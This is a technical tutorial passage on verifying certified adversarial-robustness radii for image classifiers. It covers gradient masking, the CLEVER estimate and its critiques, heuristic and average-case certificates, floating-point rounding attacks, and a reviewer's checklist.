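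If a classifier gives different predictions at two points within ε of an input, at most one of them can match the correct label. The classifier must therefore be wrong somewhere within that distance, which adds to the robust error.

Suppose that every classifier with an ordinary error of 5% or less has a boundary within ε of at least 30% of the inputs. Then none of them can have a robust error below 25%, so any classifier with a lower robust error must have an ordinary error above 5%. If some accurate classifier has boundaries farther than ε from nearly all the inputs, the inequality doesn't imply this tradeoff.

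When labels are noisy, the sum of the two errors is also at least the probability that two independent labels for the same input disagree. If they disagree 10% of the time, the sum is at least 10%, however robust the classifier is.

Bahmani summarises the result by saying that robustness requires a loss of accuracy when no nearly optimal predictor is smooth. "Smooth" here means that the output changes little within distance ε, which is different from having a small β. A linear classifier has β = 0 but isn't smooth in this sense if its boundary passes close to many inputs. Rescaling the scores can also make β as small as we like without changing any predictions. The theorem therefore limits what a classifier can achieve at a given radius, but we can't infer from it how much a curvature penalty must reduce accuracy.

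On CIFAR-10, at least, robustness at a radius of 36/255 doesn't require accuracy as low as the convolutional network's, which is near 61%. LipNeXt scores much higher, both without perturbation and certified at that radius. The convolutional network's low accuracy more likely reflects its small size, the accuracy target and the penalty, which acts on an upper bound on curvature and so discourages some networks whose true curvature would have been harmless.

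## Checking a claimed certificate

A claimed radius can be false even when the theorem behind it is correct, if someone put a wrong number into the formula. In most of the errors below, people leave out β or estimate it from samples instead of proving it.

### A linear estimate reported as a guarantee

The simplest error is to report m/g as a certified radius. In the example network, that overstates the true ℓ2 radius by about 15%.

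A reader can check a claimed radius by comparing it with the smallest value of m/g across all rivals. Certificates built from K or β allow for a margin that falls at a rate of at least g all the way to the boundary, so they cannot exceed m/g. A claimed radius equal to m/g is valid only with a proof that the margin is linear or never bends downward. A larger radius needs a method that also evaluates the margin away from the input, such as Singla and Feizi's optimisation.

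### A small gradient taken for safety

The ratio m/g is most misleading when g is close to zero. Take the one-dimensional margin

m(t) = 1 − 100t²

at t = 0. Its gradient there is zero, so the linear estimate is infinite, yet the prediction flips at t = 0.1. The gradient certificate gets this case right. The second derivative is −200 everywhere, so β = 200, and the certified radius is √(2/200) = 0.1, which is exact.

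A gradient-based attack can fail here too. If PGD starts at t = 0, it gets a zero gradient, so it never moves and finds no adversarial example. This is gradient masking, where a network's gradients don't help an attack find adversarial examples that exist. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, also counts it as masking when gradients are too small, too noisy or in the wrong direction. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, and notes that exposing it usually means designing a stronger attack for the particular network, which takes time.

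In this example, a random starting point is enough. The slope is already −2 at t = 0.01, so the attack moves straight to the boundary.

Masking can also come from the output layer. Multiplying the example network's scores by 100 leaves the robust radius at 0.2425 but raises the margin at (0.25, 0) to 46.2. The softmax probability p of the predicted class then differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²⁰, and double-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Because the gradient of p contains the factor p(1 − p), it is computed as zero, and a gradient attack on the probabilities can't take a first step. An attack on the scores works as well as before.

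A reviewer should therefore attack the scores, start from several random points, and try an attack that doesn't use gradients. If one of these finds a much smaller perturbation than the original attack did, masking is the likely reason.

### Constants estimated from samples

CLEVER, the method of *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimates the local Lipschitz constant K(R), the largest gradient norm in a ball of radius R around the input. For one rival, it works as follows:

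1. Draw 1,024 random points in the ball, compute the margin's gradient norm at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima.
4. Use the upper end of the fitted distribution as K(R), and report the smaller of m/K(R) and R.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. The maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distribution. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit, and the gradient norms in the ball also have a finite maximum. The fit passed a statistical test for nearly all images, but such a test checks the fit only against the sampled values.

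Some scores exceed the distance at which an attack succeeds, so they are not valid lower bounds. For the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, this happened on 15% to 25% of images in ℓ2, depending on the target class. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it happened on at most 4%. The paper describes the excess on Inception-v3 as fairly small. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, however, the average score against the runner-up class was 0.599, while the attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.262.

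### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and constructs a network for which CLEVER's estimate fails completely. Put a rounding step in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

With c = 255, this reduces each input to 8-bit precision and otherwise leaves the network working as before. But the output is now constant between steps, so its gradient is zero at almost every point. Every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimated K(R) is zero and the score is R, its maximum.

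A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant K, so one could object that CLEVER doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaces the jumps with steep ramps, which make K finite. Suppose the input has one coordinate and the ramps cover one hundred-millionth of its range. There is then a 99.5% probability that all 512,000 samples miss the ramps, although the slope on the ramps is 100 million times that of the original network.

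He adds that this can happen by accident. For instance, sigmoid units can saturate until their gradients round to zero, and CLEVER's output does not show when this has happened.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the method is for designers who can see the whole network. A designer who knows about the rounding step can run that step as usual but treat its derivative as 1 when computing gradients, because h(x) is close to x. This technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

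They tested CLEVER on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two transformations that mask gradients. The average score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 when they cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking didn't inflate the scores. They also point out that CLEVER uses class scores instead of probabilities, and that if it samples many points, some should fall outside a small flat region.

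The reply deals with transformations the designer knows about, but Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the staircase can remove it. He was worried about the user who doesn't know, and the reply offers no way to detect masking inside the network. It also can't rule out a steep region where no sample landed. CLEVER may still be useful for comparing networks, but its score is not a certified radius.

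Weng and colleagues extend the method to β. Their theorem, published six years before Entesari and colleagues' version, gives the closed-form radius with a local constant. They estimate the constant by sampling Hessian norms in the ball. On a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10, the estimated radius against the runner-up class averaged 0.026, compared with 0.024 from the original method and an average attack distance of 0.101. A valid bound can't exceed the attack's distance, but an estimate below that distance isn't necessarily valid.

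Sampling β would give a badly wrong result for a ReLU network, which has no finite β. Its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, so every sample would give zero, and the formula would return m/g.

The printed theorem also wrongly measures the gradient in the perturbation norm, although the proof uses the dual norm. The two norms are the same for ℓ2, the only case Weng and colleagues tested. For ℓ∞ perturbations of the example network, the printed version uses g = 1.573 instead of 2.073 and gives a radius of 0.234, but the true radius is 0.200. An attack that lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by 0.23 each stays within the printed radius but brings the margin to −0.073.

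### A general error term for the linear model

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, replace the curvature term βr²/2 with a more general one. Let ω(r) be the most by which the linear model can overestimate the margin after a step of length r or less, starting from any input. The margin stays positive throughout the ball if

m − gr − ω(r) > 0.

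The quantity m is the smallest margin of the correct class over the other classes, so one gradient covers all of them. If m has a smoothness constant β, then ω(r) is at most βr²/2, and the earlier condition follows. But ω(r) is also defined for ReLU networks and when m has kinks.

Kinks make the bound much weaker, though. The margin 1 − |x| from earlier has slope +1 just to the left of zero, so the linear model predicts that a step r to the right raises the margin by r. The margin instead falls by almost r, so ω(r) is 2r. Near zero, where m is about 1 and g = 1, the condition becomes 1 − 3r > 0 and certifies a radius of only 1/3. The true radius is about 1, which the Lipschitz certificate m/K also gives.

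For a real network, nobody can compute ω(r) exactly. To estimate it, Finlay and Oberman measure the linear model's error for sampled images and perturbations, keep the largest error in each batch, and fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. Their estimate is the value that a draw from the fitted distribution exceeds with probability 0.001. They do this once for the whole data set, so each new image needs only one network run and one gradient. Because ω(r) is estimated, they call the result a heuristic measure of robustness and report that it fails on some test images.

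Their training method penalises the squared dual norm of the loss gradient. To avoid differentiating through the gradient computation, they take a step of 0.01 along the gradient direction and divide the change in the loss by the step length. This change includes the linear model's error over the step, so they argue that the penalty also keeps ω small. On ImageNet, training took about 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without the penalty.

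The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network gets wrong or fails to protect against ℓ∞ perturbations. The attack columns use the best of four attacks on each of 1,000 images, and one of the four uses no gradients.

| Training | No perturbation | Heuristic bound, 2/255 | Attacks, 2/255 | Heuristic bound, 8/255 | Attacks, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.36% | 100% | 70.82% | 100% | 98.94% |
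| Adversarial, at 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.02% | 16.80% | 100% | 53.90% |
| Adversarial, at 8/255 | 16.33% | 26.59% | 22.86% | 58.32% | 46.02% |
| Weak gradient penalty | 6.45% | 19.40% | 24.92% | 100% | 70.41% |
| Strong gradient penalty | 9.02% | 20.66% | 18.47% | 55.30% | 58.69% |

The strong penalty cut the success rate of attacks of size 2/255 to about a quarter of what it was after standard training. Adversarial training resisted these attacks slightly better but took at least twice as long. On ImageNet, the strong penalty reduced top-5 error (the correct class is not among the five highest scores) under attacks of this size from 90% to 53%.

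The table also shows how a reviewer can test a certificate over a whole data set. If a certificate is valid, the share of images it leaves unprotected must be at least as large as the share an attack breaks. For the weak penalty at 2/255, the bound leaves 19.40% unprotected, but the attacks broke 24.92%. The attack figure is also higher for adversarial training at 2/255 and for the strong penalty at 8/255.

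The results support Finlay and Oberman's claim that their penalty doesn't mask gradients. A masked network can have small gradients but a large ω, as the function 1 − 100t² does at t = 0. With a strong penalty for ℓ2 perturbations, the average gradient norm fell from 3.05 to 0.35, and the estimate of ω(0.5) fell from 1.80 to 0.02.

They also used randomised smoothing to check the heuristic. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, smoothing certified 53% of images for the network with the strong penalty, compared with 67% for the heuristic bound. But the comparison can't confirm the estimate of ω, because smoothing certifies a different classifier.

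### Guarantees on average over inputs

Estimates such as CLEVER have no proven error rate. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) also allows some errors but proves a limit on how often they occur. Its proxy certificate replaces most of the 2,000 network runs per image in its version of randomised smoothing. The proxy runs the network on one noisy copy of the image and approves the prediction if the predicted class's score exceeds a threshold.

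To set the threshold, they take a few hundred unlabelled inputs from the same source as the future ones and run the full smoothing certificate on each. An approval can be false only where the full certificate fails, so they choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of those inputs. For a target rate of 5%, they tighten the limit to allow for attacks:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

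At r = 0.12 and σ = 0.5, this is 2.97%. With 500 calibration inputs, the proxy may approve at most 13 that the full certificate didn't cover, because the method adds one to that count and divides by 501.

This guarantees that, on average, the proxy will approve a prediction that a perturbation has changed for at most 5% of future inputs. The average is over inputs, calibration sets and random noise.

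The 5% guarantee doesn't bound the chance of error for any particular input. If 4% of inputs are fragile and the proxy approves every one of them each time, the guarantee still holds, but approval offers those inputs no protection. The ordinary smoothing certificate, by contrast, has a small failure probability that applies to each input separately.

The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the proxy approved 47% of the images. False approvals made up 2.8% of all images, so about 6% of approvals were false, rising to about 12% for cats and deer. These counts seem to include every approval that the full certificate didn't confirm, so some of those images may be robust. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which inputs to submit, for instance only pictures of deer.

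The proxy's advantage is speed. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, 56% of images passed the proxy check with 51 network runs per image, 50 of them to find the predicted class. Full smoothing certified 70% with 2,000 runs per image. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large data sets.

### Rounding error

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes an attack that uses rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii. In the weaker of two threat models, it succeeded more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear classifier for MNIST, and up to 15% on a neural network. Linear classifiers are especially vulnerable because their certified radius is exact. The decision boundary touches the edge of the certified ball, so a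 tiny rounding error can put an adversarial example inside it.

Rounding can also cause a large error in the gradient certificate. Let m = 1, g = 1 and β = 10⁻⁷, for which the correct radius is just below 1. In single precision, the formula (√(g² + 2βm) − g)/β returns 1.19. Comparing this with m/g reveals the error, since 1.19 is greater than m/g = 1. The equivalent form recommended earlier, 2m/(g + √(g² + 2βm)), gives 1.00, which still needs rounding down.

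Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs for which a verifier's robustness claims were false. They conclude that a reliable verifier must account for rounding both in its own computation and in the network's. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that correct bounds on a network's exact output may not hold for the deployed network, because it rounds too and its result can depend on the precision and order of operations. They misled every verifier they tested by building networks that detect these details and change their behaviour in response.

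For an ordinary network, we can allow for error in the computed scores. If each computed score is within e of its exact value throughout the ball, the margin computed at the input may be 2e too high, and the deployed network's margin at the perturbed input may be 2e too low. Subtracting 4e from m covers both errors, and we should also round up g and β. It is difficult to prove that a value of e holds on the actual hardware, and Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about deployed networks take much more computation.

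### Checklist

1. **Norm.** Check that g uses the dual of the perturbation norm and that β uses matching norms.
2. **Radius.** Recompute it from m, g and β, and round down. A closed-form or Lipschitz radius above the smallest m/g is wrong.
3. **Source of β.** Ask for a derivation from the weights and activations. A value that changes with the random seed is an estimate. For a ReLU network, any finite β claimed over all inputs needs an explanation.
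4. **Where β holds.** Check that the certified ball stays inside the region where the constant is valid, and that the constant is for the margin, not for a single class score.
5. **Rivals.** Look for a radius against every other class, or a proof that the omitted classes are farther away.
6. **Label.** Ask whether the claim is about the correct label or only the predicted one.
7. **Type of guarantee.** Find out whether the claim holds for each input or only on average, and whether it covers the original network or a smoothed one.
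8. **Arithmetic.** Ask which precision the certificate and the deployed network use, and what allowance the radius includes for rounding.
9. **Attack.** Search inside the certified radius, using the class scores, several random starts and at least one attack without gradients. Measure any successful perturbation in the stated norm at higher precision. For a certificate that claims certainty, one success inside the radius refutes the claim, but a failed search doesn't confirm it.
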